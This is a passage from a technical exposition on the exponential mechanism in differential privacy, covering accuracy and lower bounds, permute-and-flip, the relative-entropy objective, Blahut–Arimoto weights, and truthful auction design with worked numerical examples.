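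for any s that leaves some mass in G_s. Mustafi and Mukherjee (2026), in *On the Stability of Spherical Hellinger-Kantorovich Flows*, state it for volumes, with the total volume divided by the near-optimal volume in place of 1/μ(G_s). McSherry and Talwar's earlier version, for non-negative scores, guarantees an expected score of at least q* − 3t whenever t is at least (1/η)·ln(q*/(t·μ(G_t))). It depends on the size of the best score, which the newer bound does not.

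When outputs have many dimensions, those close to the best can occupy a very small volume, which weakens the bound. Suppose an output consists of k settings between 0 and 1, and the score falls by 1,000 times the largest deviation from the best settings. The outputs within s points of the best fill a volume of at least (s/1000)^k, so the logarithm in the bound grows in proportion to k. With η = 1/2 and s = 2k, the bound on the expected shortfall is about 16 points for one setting and 100 points for ten.

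### What no private mechanism can avoid

In the worst case, no ε-differentially private selection rule can avoid the term ln|R|. Suppose n voters each name one of K candidates, and each candidate's score is the number of votes received. Consider the K unanimous electorates, one for each candidate. Any two of them differ in n records, so the probability of any output differs between them by a factor of at most exp(εn).

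Suppose that a private mechanism picks the wrong candidate with probability at most β in every unanimous electorate. When everyone votes for candidate 1, each of the other K − 1 candidates must still win with probability at least (1 − β)·exp(−εn), because each would win with probability at least 1 − β if everyone switched to it. These wins exclude one another and are all errors, so together they can have a probability of at most β. Therefore

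(K − 1)·(1 − β)·exp(−εn) ≤ β, which means n ≥ (1/ε)·(ln(K − 1) + ln((1 − β)/β)).

For 1,000 candidates with ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 9.85. So with nine voters, every private mechanism has some unanimous electorate in which it picks a candidate with no votes more than 5% of the time. A large electorate does not help, because the same argument applies after adding any number of votes split equally among the candidates. This is called a packing argument. Many datasets each need a large probability for a different output, and privacy forces each of those outputs to have some probability on every dataset.

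The exponential mechanism's guarantee was 19.8, about twice this limit, so no private mechanism can improve on the order of its error, Δ·ln|R|/ε, for every dataset. The 7.4 in the table above is consistent with this, because a base measure lowers the error on some datasets by raising it on others.

Aldà and Simon, in *On the Optimality of the Exponential Mechanism*, prove a worst-case result of the same kind for sorting and also study average error on symmetric graphs. In a sorting example, a website publishes the counts of its r most common passwords, in descending order and without the passwords. The score of a proposed list is minus the sum of the absolute errors in its r entries. Exchanging one record lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the sensitivity is 2. If the output can be any point in r-dimensional space, the normaliser is constant, and the exponential mechanism is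 equivalent to adding independent Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each entry.

The expected total error is thus 2r/ε. For ten entries at ε = 0.1, that is 200, or 20 per entry. Aldà and Simon show that any private mechanism must have a worst-case expected error of at least a constant times r/ε, provided that ε is at most 1/8 and the counts can add up to at least r(r + 1)/(4ε) + r, which is 285 users in the example. They also assume at least as many possible passwords as users. The exponential mechanism is therefore optimal here up to a constant factor, which they do not specify. That factor matters in practice, since doubling the error can reduce accuracy as much as a substantial cut in ε.

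### Permute-and-flip

For selection from a finite list, a better constant is available. McKenna and Sheldon (2020), in *Permute-and-Flip*, proposed a mechanism that needs the same inputs as the exponential mechanism with equal base weights, runs about as fast and is never less accurate. It works as follows:

1. Find the best score, q*.
2. Put the candidates in random order.
3. For each candidate r in turn, flip a coin that comes up heads with probability p_r = exp(ε·(q(d, r) − q*)/(2Δ)).
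4. Return the first candidate whose coin comes up heads.

The best candidate has p_r = 1, so permute-and-flip always returns a candidate. The exponential mechanism can run in almost the same way, by drawing a candidate at random, flipping its coin, and, if the coin comes up tails, putting the candidate back and drawing again. Permute-and-flip removes the candidate after tails, so a poor candidate has only one chance to be selected.

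Suppose two candidates' scores differ by 1 and ε = Δ = 1. In permute-and-flip, the worse candidate's coin comes up heads with probability exp(−1/2), about 0.607. The mechanism selects that candidate only if it comes first in the random order and its coin comes up heads, which has probability 0.303. The exponential mechanism selects it with probability 0.607/1.607, or 0.378.

To check privacy we need the probability of each candidate. Let every candidate arrive at an independent random time between 0 and 1, which produces a random order. If r arrives at time u, another candidate s blocks it by arriving earlier and getting heads, and this has probability u·p_s. Averaging over u gives

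Pr[r] = p_r · ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − u·p_s) du,

where the product runs over all the candidates except r.

One person's record can at most raise r's score by Δ and lower every other score by Δ. This is the worst case for r because Pr[r] rises with r's score and falls when another candidate's score rises. Since only differences between scores matter, the effect is the same as raising r's score alone by 2Δ.

So raise r gradually. As long as r is below the top, only p_r changes, and a rise of x points multiplies Pr[r] by exactly exp(εx/(2Δ)). Once r is at the top, p_r stays at 1, and a further rise of x multiplies every other candidate's p_s by y = exp(−εx/(2Δ)). Substituting v = uy, the new probability is

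(1/y) · ∫₀^y ∏ (1 − v·p_s) dv,

with the old values of p_s. The integrand is never negative and y is at most 1, so this integral is at most the old one, and Pr[r] grows by a factor of at most 1/y = exp(εx/(2Δ)). Over the full rise of 2Δ, the two stages together multiply Pr[r] by at most exp(ε), which is what ε-differential privacy requires. McKenna and Sheldon reach the same conclusion by differentiating the logarithm of Pr[r].

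### Never worse, and at most twice as good

The formula also shows why permute-and-flip is more accurate. The exponential mechanism picks r with probability p_r/Z, where Z is the sum of all the p's. Permute-and-flip replaces the constant 1/Z with the integral, which leaves out r's own factor, 1 − u·p_r. That factor is smaller for better candidates, so the integral is larger for them, and permute-and-flip moves probability from worse candidates to better ones. McKenna and Sheldon prove that, for every set of scores and every t, permute-and-flip is no more likely than the exponential mechanism to have a shortfall of t or more. Its expected shortfall is also no higher.

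Permute-and-flip's expected shortfall is always at least half that of the exponential mechanism. "Permute-and-Flip: A New Mechanism for Differentially Private Selection" reports no case below half, but leaves open whether one is possible. To prove the bound, let p_r be candidate r's exponential weight, scaled so that the best candidate has weight 1, and let Z be the sum of all the weights. The exponential mechanism picks r with probability p_r/Z, and permute-and-flip picks it with probability p_r times the integral of ∏_{s≠r}(1 − u·p_s) over u from 0 to 1. Bernoulli's inequality gives 1 − u·p ≥ (1 − u)^p for p between 0 and 1, so the integral is at least 1/(1 + Z − p_r). The exponential mechanism's probability of picking r is therefore at most 1 + (1 − p_r)/Z times permute-and-flip's. This factor never exceeds 2, because the best candidate alone makes Z at least 1. Expected shortfall is the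 sum of each candidate's shortfall times its probability, so the exponential mechanism's is also at most twice permute-and-flip's.

If there is a single best candidate, 1/Z is also the exponential mechanism's chance of picking it. The factor gets close to 2 only when that chance is close to 1. Permute-and-flip can therefore nearly halve the error when errors are already rare, but it helps little when many candidates score close to the best.

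McKenna and Sheldon's experiments fall mostly at the favourable end. They computed the expected errors of permute-and-flip and the exponential mechanism on five benchmark datasets, each with 1,024 candidates. When the task was to choose the most common value in one dataset at ε = 0.04, permute-and-flip had an expected error of about 5.4, and the exponential mechanism's was 1.84 times as large. The exponential mechanism would have needed an ε about 1.27 times as large to match permute-and-flip. For the median of the same data at ε = 0.01, its error was 1.93 times as large, and it would have needed an ε 1.19 times as large. Nearly halving the error takes only a fifth to a quarter more ε here because the error falls exponentially as ε grows.

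The exponential mechanism therefore has the optimal rate but not the optimal constant. McKenna and Sheldon compare permute-and-flip with regular mechanisms, which treat all candidates alike, ignore any constant added to every score, and never make a candidate less likely when its score rises and the others fall. On a grid of scores spaced 2Δ apart, any regular mechanism with a lower expected error than permute-and-flip for some scores has a higher one for others. If ε is at least 0.96, permute-and-flip also has the lowest expected error averaged over bounded grids of this kind. For smaller ε, its average error was within about 1% of the optimum in the cases they solved by computer. The exponential mechanism's average error approached twice the optimum on larger grids at high ε.

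The worst case is less generous to the newcomer. For both mechanisms it occurs when one candidate leads and all the others tie behind it. McKenna and Sheldon's formulas give these largest expected shortfalls at ε = Δ = 1:

| Candidates | Exponential mechanism | Permute-and-flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 8.84 | 8.53 |

With a long list, the exponential mechanism rarely draws the same poor candidate twice, so it loses little by putting candidates back.

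No regular mechanism could do much better on a long list if one record can move every score by Δ in either direction. Suppose one of 1,000 candidates leads all the others by 18 points, again at ε = Δ = 1. Changing nine records can bring any one of the others level with the leader while the remaining 998 stay 18 points behind. If the mechanism falls 18 points short at most 5% of the time, the two level candidates each win with probability at least 0.475. Before the nine changes, the trailing candidate must have had a probability of at least 0.475·exp(−9). These minimum probabilities add up to 5.9% over the 999 trailing candidates, which contradicts the 5% limit. The exponential mechanism's guarantee of 19.8 is therefore close to the best possible here, and the earlier limit of 9.85 was too low.

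*The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (2021) shows that permute-and-flip gives exactly the same probabilities as adding exponentially distributed noise with mean 2Δ/ε to each score and returning the candidate with the highest total. Smith describes this variant, which lacks the bounded-range guarantee that allows a smaller bound on the total privacy loss from repeated selections.

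In the example with two candidates, suppose one changed record turns A's one-point lead over B into a one-point deficit. Under the exponential mechanism, the log-probabilities of A and B change by 0.5 in opposite directions, so the changes span a window of length 1. Under permute-and-flip, they change by 0.83 each, which gives a window of 1.66. Both mechanisms satisfy ε = 1, but permute-and-flip uses more of the privacy loss that the definition permits. Permute-and-flip is more accurate for a single selection at the same ε, but over many selections from the same data, the exponential mechanism may give more accurate answers for the same total privacy loss.

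## The objective it maximises exactly: expected score less relative entropy

The exponential mechanism exactly maximises the expected score less a penalty for departing from the base measure. The penalty is a multiple of the relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The mechanism does not in general maximise expected score alone under a privacy constraint, since permute-and-flip can achieve a higher expected score at the same ε.

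### Relative entropy as a price

Scale μ so that its total mass is 1. The relative entropy of a distribution p from μ is

KL(p‖μ) = Σ p(r)·ln(p(r)/μ(r)), summed over all outputs r.

Outputs with p(r) = 0 add nothing to the sum. If p gives some probability to an output that has no mass under μ, the relative entropy is infinite. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Taking x = μ(r)/p(r) gives

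−KL(p‖μ) = Σ p(r)·ln(μ(r)/p(r)) ≤ Σ (μ(r) − p(r)) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the outputs with positive p(r). Equality throughout requires p = μ.

Now fix a dataset, write q(r) for the score of r on it, and consider the objective

J(p) = E_p[q] − (1/η)·KL(p‖μ),

where E_p[q] is the expected score when r is drawn from p. The factor 1/η acts as a price, in score points per unit of relative entropy. For the four candidates with scores 10, 9, 7 and 2, equal base weights and η = 1/2, each unit costs 2 points:

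| Distribution | Expected score | Relative entropy | J(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Exponential mechanism with η = 1/2 | 9.23 | 0.387 | 8.46 |
| Exponential mechanism with η = 1 | 9.63 | 0.670 | 8.29 |
| Always the best candidate | 10.00 | 1.386 | 7.23 |

The exponential mechanism with η = 1/2 does best in this table, and in fact no other distribution over the four candidates does as well. To prove this, write M(r) = μ(r)·exp(η·q(r))/Z for the exponential mechanism on this dataset. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

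q(r) = (1/η)·(ln Z + ln(M(r)/μ(r))).

Substitute this into J(p). The terms in ln μ(r) cancel, which leaves

J(p) = (1/η)·ln Z − (1/η)·KL(p‖M).

The first term does not depend on p. The second is zero when p = M and negative otherwise, so M is the unique maximiser and the maximum is (1/η)·ln Z. The same proof holds for continuous outputs, with integrals in place of sums.

The formula also shows that any other distribution p falls short of the maximum by exactly KL(p‖M)/η. In the earlier example of two candidates one point apart, with η = 1/2, permute-and-flip's expected score is 0.074 points higher than the exponential mechanism's, but its extra relative entropy lowers the objective by 0.098 points, leaving it 0.024 points below the exponential mechanism's.

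The result can be stated equivalently with a constraint instead of a penalty. Among all distributions whose relative entropy from μ is at most that of M, M has the highest expected score, since any distribution with a higher score and no more relative entropy would have a larger J. Likewise, among distributions with the same expected score as M, M has the lowest relative entropy from μ. With equal base weights, KL(p‖μ) is ln|R| minus the entropy of p, so M also has the highest entropy among those distributions. Mir (2013), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, derives differentially private distributions from this principle of maximum entropy.

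Only one dataset appears in J, and neighbours do not appear at all. Privacy still comes from the score's sensitivity.

### Free energy

Physicists have used the same distribution since the nineteenth century. If a particle can be in states with energies E₁, …, E_k, then at temperature T it is in state i with probability proportional to exp(−E_i/(k_B·T)), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This is called the Gibbs distribution, and it minimises the free energy, which is the expected energy minus k_B·T times the entropy.

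Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, set out the correspondence for equal base weights. The score corresponds to minus the energy, and 1/η corresponds to k_B·T. At low temperatures the particle is nearly always in its lowest-energy state, just as a mechanism with a large η nearly always selects the best output. At very high temperatures all states are equally likely. Reversing the sign in the result for free energy gives the result for J, which Huang and Kannan use to construct payments that make truthful bidding optimal.

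They caution against inferring privacy from the temperature, because ε is not necessarily a monotone function of the output's entropy. A mechanism that returns the same output on every dataset has zero entropy and perfect privacy. Privacy depends on how much the output distribution changes with the data, which the entropy of the output on one dataset cannot measure.

### Choosing the base measure as well

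So far μ has been given. A designer with a prior p(d) over datasets could choose it too, so as to maximise the average of J. Let m(r) be the mechanism's output distribution averaged over the prior:

m(r) = Σ p(d)·M(r | d), summed over all d.

Splitting ln(M(r | d)/μ(r)) into ln(M(r | d)/m(r)) + ln(m(r)/μ(r)) and averaging gives

average of KL(M(· | d)‖μ) = I + KL(m‖μ),

where I is the average of KL(M(· | d)‖m). This quantity I is the mutual information between the data and the output. It measures how much, on average, seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the data. It is zero if the output is independent of the data, and it equals the whole entropy of the prior if the output reveals the dataset.

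For a given mechanism, I does not depend on μ, and the last term vanishes only when μ = m. The best base measure is therefore the mechanism's own output distribution, and the smallest possible penalty is the mutual information. The joint problem is to maximise

E[q] − (1/η)·I,

and its solution has the form

M(r | d) = m(r)·exp(η·q(d, r))/Z(d).

This is an exponential mechanism whose base measure m must match the distribution of its outputs. That distribution depends on η, so m does too.

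Substituting the maximum from the earlier proof reduces the problem to a choice of weights. The designer chooses μ to maximise the prior average of (1/η)·ln Z(d). The normaliser is linear in the weights and the logarithm of a linear function is concave, so every local maximum is a global one. At the optimum, define for each output

c(r) = Σ p(d)·exp(η·q(d, r))/Z(d), summed over all d.

Every output with positive weight has c(r) = 1, and every output with zero weight has c(r) at most 1. If some c(r) were above 1, moving weight towards r would raise the objective.

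### The same problem in economics and engineering

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives this formula from a model of a person who must choose among several actions without knowing their payoffs. Before choosing, the person can study the situation in any way, but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of mutual information between the true state and what he learns. One motivation for this penalty is that it is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions he needs to ask. His best strategy selects action i with probability proportional to its average chance of selection times exp(v_i/λ), where v_i is its true payoff. This is the mechanism above, with states as datasets, actions as outputs and λ = 1/η.

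Their results about the weights also apply here. Equal weights are optimal if relabelling the outputs would not change the joint distribution of their scores under the prior. This is a reason to use the textbook mechanism when the designer knows nothing in advance that favours one output over another.

Equal weights work less well when the list contains duplicates. Suppose a train and a bus have the same score, so each has probability 1/2. If the designer lists the bus twice, as a red bus and a blue bus, equal weights give the buses a combined probability of 2/3, although the real choice is unchanged. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to the same formula in 1960. The optimal weights avoid this problem because they divide the bus's original weight between its two entries. Any split works, so the optimal μ is not always unique.

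Some outputs get no weight even though they are sometimes the best. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a train always has a payoff of 1/2, while a red bus and a blue bus each have a payoff of 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the correlation between the buses' payoffs is −0.4, both are 0 in 15% of cases, and the train is then the best choice. At η = 2.5, the optimal weight on the train is still zero, because the entropy penalty for detecting those cases would exceed the gain in expected payoff.

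The same problem appears in rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. The minimum number of bits needed to describe a source, if the reconstruction may differ from the original by a given average distortion, is the smallest mutual information compatible with that distortion. If distortion is minus the score, η is the extra information needed per unit of distortion removed, at the margin.

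Mir connected this theory to differential privacy. She replaced the bit rate with the information that leaks to an adversary, and the limit on distortion with a limit on the loss of utility. The survey *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) counts this among the earliest such treatments.

### A rare value in the data

Suppose the data consist of one value, which is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 or 1, and it scores 1 if it matches the value and 0 if not. Let w be the base weight on output 1. The normalisers are

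Z(1) = w·exp(η) + 1 − w and Z(0) = (1 − w)·exp(η) + w.

If both outputs have positive weight, c(1) = 1 and c(0) = 1, which means that

0.1·exp(η)/Z(1) + 0.9/Z(0) = 1,
0.1/Z(1) + 0.9·exp(η)/Z(0) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that 0.1/Z(1) = 0.9/Z(0), so both equal 1/(exp(η) + 1). Solving for the weight gives

w = (0.1·exp(η) − 0.9)/(exp(η) − 1).

This is positive only if exp(η) is greater than 9, which means η must exceed ln 9, about 2.20. Below that threshold, the best weight on output 1 is zero, so the mechanism returns 0 whatever the data. This answer is right 90% of the time.

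| η | Weight on output 1 | Chance of output 1 when the value is 1 | Expected score | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.028 | 0.263 | 0.924 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.553 | 0.953 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.835 | 0.982 | 0.235 |
| 6 | 0.098 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.308 |

As η grows, the weight on output 1 approaches 0.1, the frequency of that value. At η = 3, the best weight is only slightly more than half of 0.1, so using the limit there would be a mistake.

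Equal weights at η = 3 give randomised response, which reports the true value 95.3% of the time. Its expected score is also 0.953, but its mutual information is 0.210 instead of 0.134. Subtracting 1/3 of a point per unit of mutual information leaves 0.882, which is less than the 0.900 from ignoring the data.

### The Blahut–Arimoto iteration

Larger problems rarely have a formula for the weights. The standard way to compute them is an algorithm that, as *F-BLEAU* (2019) notes, Blahut and Arimoto proposed independently for the rate-distortion problem. It starts from any μ that gives every output some weight, and repeats two steps:

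1. Compute the exponential mechanism M(r | d) for the current μ.
2. Replace μ by that mechanism's output distribution m.

Step 1 finds the best mechanism for the current base measure, and step 2 finds the best base measure for the current mechanism, so the objective never falls. Together the steps multiply each weight μ(r) by c(r), so an output's weight grows while c(r) is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. An output that starts with zero weight stays at zero, so the starting μ must give every output on the list positive weight.

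In the binary example at η = 3, starting from equal weights, the weight on output 1 falls to 0.138 after one round, then to 0.083, 0.069 and 0.063. It reaches 0.058 in the eighth round.

Each round sums over every possible dataset, but two datasets can be merged if each output has the same score on both. If a hundred people have one bit each and the score depends only on how many bits are 1, the sum has 101 terms instead of 2^100.

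Researchers have used the algorithm mainly for location privacy, where a phone reports a randomised position instead of its true one. The usual guarantee is geo-indistinguishability, which lets the probability of a report differ between two true positions by a factor of at most exp(ε × the distance between them). If the score is minus the distance between the true and reported positions, moving the true position by x kilometres changes every score by at most x, so the proof for the exponential mechanism gives a guarantee of 2η per kilometre. *PRIVIC* (2022), which uses the algorithm to collect location data gradually, states this guarantee. It also notes that the limit of the iteration depends on the starting distribution as well as on the prior, which matters when the optimum is not unique.

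More complicated release problems can lack the concavity that makes a single run enough. *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion* (2026) adapts the iteration to data released in several stages. Its algorithm for mutual information runs from several starting points and keeps the best result.

### Average information and worst-case privacy

The optimal μ depends on the prior and on η but not on the actual data, so the mechanism is still 2ηΔ-private. But it is optimal with respect to an average amount of information, while differential privacy limits the worst case. The average and the worst case can differ greatly when an output is rare.

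In the binary example at η = 2.2, just above the threshold, the mechanism returns 1 only about three times in 10,000. When it does, the probability that the true value is 1 rises from 10% to 90%. Output 1 is 81 times as likely under one value as under the other, so the mechanism's ε is about 4.4, whereas ε is zero at any η below ln 9. The mutual information is only about 0.0005, because it is an average and the revealing output is so rare.

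Above the threshold, ε is η + ln 9. At η = 3 this is about 5.20, a little better than the general theorem's 6, but randomised response achieves the same expected score of 0.953 with ε = 3. At ε = 5.20, randomised response is wrong 0.55% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the mechanism that is optimal for mutual information. That mechanism is therefore not the best under a worst-case constraint, and finding the base measure that suits an ε constraint is a separate problem.

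*On the Relation Between Identifiability, Differential Privacy and Mutual-Information Privacy* (Wang, Ying and Zhang, 2014) bounds the gap for mechanisms that publish an altered copy of a whole database, with the expected number of altered rows as the distortion. It shows that, for distortions in a certain range, some mechanism with the least mutual information has an ε that exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most ε_X. This constant is the largest value of ln(p(d)/p(d′)) over neighbouring databases, so it measures how uneven the prior is. In the binary example, ε_X = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which equals the excess of 5.20 over 3. If all databases are equally likely, ε_X is zero, so in this range some mechanism with the least mutual information also achieves the smallest ε.

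When the prior is uneven, differential privacy and identifiability also favour different mechanisms. Differential privacy limits how much the output can change the odds that an adversary who knows the prior assigns to two neighbouring databases. Identifiability, as Wang and colleagues define it, limits the odds after the adversary has seen the output. In the binary example at η = 3, the mutual-information optimum keeps those odds to at most exp(3), about 20:1, whatever the output. Under randomised response with ε = 3, an output of 0 raises the odds that the value is 0 from 9:1 to 181:1. The two mechanisms have the same expected score, but the first does better on identifiability and the second on differential privacy.

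Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found similar conflicts in location data. Researchers had usually judged mechanisms by an adversary's average error in guessing the user's position. A mechanism can do well on that measure by alternating between the user's true position and a distant one, which leaves the adversary with little uncertainty. Oya and colleagues therefore also measured conditional entropy, the average uncertainty remaining after the adversary sees the report. For a fixed prior, maximising it is the same as minimising mutual information. In tests on two real datasets, no mechanism did well on every privacy criterion.

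A worst-case guarantee implies an average one. For an observer who already knows everyone else's records, the output of an ε-differentially private mechanism carries at most ε units of information about the remaining person. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) uses this bound to analyse people who value their privacy. An average guarantee under only one prior does not imply a worst-case one, as the example at η = 2.2 shows. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) instead limits the information the output carries about each person, given everyone else's records, under every possible prior. This condition is equivalent to differential privacy with a small δ, but not to the stricter version with δ = 0.

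## Setting prices and reporting truthfully

McSherry and Talwar's auctions belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people still report honestly. Their main example is the unlimited-supply auction, in which a seller collects bids and then sets one price for everyone. The seller might offer music files or pay-per-view films, where another copy costs almost nothing to produce.

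Each bidder i submits a demand curve b_i(p), the number of copies he would buy at price p, for prices between 0 and 1. The curve never rises with the price. The score of a price is the revenue it would bring in:

q(b, p) = p·Σ b_i(p), summed over all bidders.

McSherry and Talwar assume that no bidder spends more than 1 at any price, so p·b_i(p) ≤ 1. One bidder therefore contributes between 0 and 1 to the revenue at each price. Altering that bidder's bid changes every score by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the general theorem gives ε = 2η.

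### How much revenue the seller gives up

Let OPT be the revenue at the best single price and m the number of copies sold at that price. With a uniform base measure on the interval from 0 to 1, McSherry and Talwar's guarantee is an expected revenue of at least

OPT − (3/η)·ln(e + η²·OPT·m).

The proof requires only a lower bound on the mass of the near-best prices. A price slightly below the best one sells at least m copies, so lowering the price by x reduces revenue by at most xm. Prices within t/m below the best one therefore earn within t of OPT, and their total mass is t/m. The general accuracy theorem then guarantees an expected revenue of at least OPT − 3t whenever t ≥ (1/η)·ln(OPT·m/t²). The value t = (1/η)·ln(e + η²·OPT·m) satisfies this condition because it is at least 1/η. If t exceeds OPT, the guarantee is trivially true. Revenue may collapse just above the best price, as in the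 pumpkin sale, but the proof uses only the prices below it.

Suppose 10,000 bidders each want one copy and value it at 1. Then OPT and m are both 10,000, and at ε = 0.1 the formula allows a loss of 746. With s = 20, the newer bound on the expected shortfall is 164.

Roth restricts the seller to a finite grid of prices, which makes the calculation simpler. Take 10,000 bidders with values between 0 and 1, a grid step of 1/10,000, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05. The grid has 10,000 prices, so with probability at least 95% the revenue falls short of the best grid price's by at most

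(2/0.1)·ln(10,000/0.05) ≈ 244.

Rounding the best price down to the grid loses at most 1/10,000 per buyer, or 1 in total, so the total shortfall is at most about 245. If the best price would earn 5,000, that is just under 5%. A coarser grid gives a slightly better guarantee. With a step of 1/500, rounding can lose up to 20, but the first term falls to 184, for a total of 204.

McSherry and Talwar also let the seller divide the market by attributes such as age or income and charge each segment its own price. The number of permitted divisions enters the revenue bound only through its logarithm, so the seller can search a large set of divisions with a modest reduction in the bound.

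### Why a lie gains little

These guarantees compare revenue with the most that the *reported* bids allow, so they mean little if bidders misreport their values. A bidder has a reason to understate his value, since a lower bid may lower the price.

Differential privacy limits what he can gain. Let u(r) be his utility from outcome r, between 0 and 1. Let d contain his true report and d′ a false one, with everyone else's reports the same. Each outcome is at most exp(ε) times as likely under d′ as under d, so

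E[u(M(d′))] ≤ exp(ε)·E[u(M(d))].

Subtracting the honest bidder's expected utility from both sides shows that he can gain at most (exp(ε) − 1)·E[u(M(d))] by lying. This is at most exp(ε) − 1, or about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. Both bounds hold whatever the others report and whatever the bidder wants. The first is proportional to his expected utility from reporting honestly, so at ε = 0.1 a bidder who expects a utility of 0.3 can gain at most about 0.03.

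The true limit on the gain from misreporting is lower. The one-bit problem solved earlier implies that changing one record can raise the probability of an event by at most (exp(ε) − 1)/(exp(ε) + 1), which is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1. A person whose utility lies between 0 and 1 therefore cannot raise their expected utility by more than this amount.

The argument extends to coalitions. If k bidders coordinate their lies, k records change, so their total expected utility grows by a factor of at most exp(kε). McSherry and Talwar note that side payments within the group make no difference, because the bound applies to the total. At ε = 0.1, two colluders can raise their joint utility by at most 22% and five by at most 65%. With seven, the bound allows joint utility to double, so it protects only against coalitions that are small compared with 1/ε. A similar bound applies to a bidder who lies to influence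 several later auctions, with the auctions' values of ε added together.

Roth compares this auction with an exactly truthful one that Balcan, Blum, Hartline and Mansour proposed in 2005, whose revenue shortfall is of order √n for n bidders. The private auction's shortfall is of order (ln n)/ε. If ε stays fixed, this is far smaller in a large market, but the possible gain from lying stays fixed too. Roth suggests ε = 1/√n, which makes that gain vanish as the market grows. The shortfall is then of order √n·ln n, which is larger than the exactly truthful auction's but still a vanishing share of revenue if revenue grows in proportion to n. With 10,000 bidders, this choice means ε = 0.01, and the upper bound on the shortfall rises from 245 to about 2,440.

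### When lying costs nothing either

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that the proof gives bidders no reason to prefer telling the truth. It applies equally to any two reports, so if a bidder can gain almost nothing by lying, he can also lose almost nothing. For ε below 1, they show that any two reports give him expected utilities within 2ε of each other.

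Worse, lying can be the better choice whatever the other bidders do. Nissim and colleagues give an example with two possible prices, 0.5 and 1. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose a hundred buyers each value a film at 1.20, though some might have valued it at only 0.70, and the seller uses ε = 0.1. If everyone is honest, a price of 1 would earn 100 and a price of 0.5 would earn 50, so the mechanism picks the lower price 7.6% of the time. A buyer who claims a value of 0.70 raises that chance to 7.9%. He can still buy at whatever price the seller posts, so the lie saves him 0.0018 on average and costs him nothing.

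Every buyer faces the same choice, and if all hundred understate their values, the mechanism picks the lower price 92.4% of the time and expected revenue falls from 96 to 54. The revenue guarantee still holds for the bids the seller received.

Roth's answer is to make bids binding, so that a bidder gets a copy only if he bids at least the price. An honest bid is then best at any fixed price, and the bound on the gain from lying still applies. A large lie can now reduce the bidder's expected utility. If the other 99 buyers are honest, a buyer who claims 0.70 gets the film only when the price is 0.5, and his expected utility drops from 0.238 to 0.056. But the effect depends on how much he would gain from buying at the higher price. If he valued the film at 1.001, he would still benefit from understating his value.

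### A lottery that punishes misreports

Nissim and colleagues make truthful reporting strictly optimal by adding a second mechanism. With a small probability π, the seller ignores the bids and draws a price at random. Each bidder must then buy if his reported value is at least that price, and cannot buy otherwise. The rest of the time, the seller runs the exponential mechanism. A lie cannot change the random price, so it can only make a bidder miss a purchase he wanted or force him into one he did not want.

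Let γ be the least that any lie costs when the price that best exposes it comes up, and let w be the smallest probability with which the random draw selects such a price. A lie then costs at least πwγ on average through the random price, and gains less than 2ε through the exponential mechanism. Honesty is therefore the best policy if

π·w·γ ≥ 2ε.

The punishment deters lying only because privacy keeps the gain from lying small. Nissim and colleagues show this with n bidders whose values are either 1/n or slightly more than 1, and a seller who usually charges the revenue-maximising price, either 1/n or 1. If everyone else reports 1/n, a single high bidder who reports honestly raises the price from 1/n to 1 and loses most of his surplus from buying. A small chance of punishment cannot outweigh what he gains by lying, so everyone reporting 1/n is an equilibrium, and the seller earns 1/n per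 bidder.

The lottery also works outside auctions. Suppose a planner is placing two schools in three cities. If a resident of city A claims to live in city B, the planner may assign him to B's school even when A also has one.

McSherry and Talwar gave no rule for choosing ε, which Nissim and colleagues list as a further weakness. In the lottery, a smaller ε allows a smaller π but makes the exponential mechanism less accurate. Balancing the loss from π against the loss from inaccuracy gives an expected shortfall per person of order √(ln n/n) for a fixed set of outcomes, so the lottery is nearly optimal in a large enough population.

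The number of buyers needed can be very large. Nissim and Xiao's *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* works through a digital good with prices from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Buyers' values lie on the same scale but can also be zero, and each buyer has a preference worth 0.005 for owning the good. Any lie changes the bidder's purchase at one or more of the 100 prices, and he loses at least 0.005 there, so he loses at least 0.00005 on average under a random price. With π = 0.1, the condition requires ε to be at most 0.0000025. At that ε, the exponential mechanism's revenue guarantee, again with 95% probability, allows a shortfall of about 6.1 million times the top price. The sharper limit on the gain from lying would reduce this to about 1.5 million times the top price, so the guarantee is useful only in a market with many millions of buyers.

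Nissim and Xiao also allow for bidders who dislike the loss of privacy itself. If a bidder would pay up to c per unit of ε to avoid it, the most they could gain by lying grows from 2ε to (2 + c)ε. Bidders with a very large c may still lie, but each reduces the best achievable revenue by at most 1.

### Payments that make honesty exactly optimal

When the aim is social welfare, the total value people get from the outcome, Huang and Kannan add payments to the exponential mechanism. These payments make honest reporting exactly optimal, without a lottery.

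Each person i reports a value b_i(r) between 0 and 1 for every outcome r. The score is the sum of the reported values, which has sensitivity 1, so η = ε/2. The mechanism maximises expected welfare minus the entropy penalty, KL(M‖μ)/η. This lets Huang and Kannan adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the standard truthful method. VCG picks the outcome with the highest welfare and charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others.

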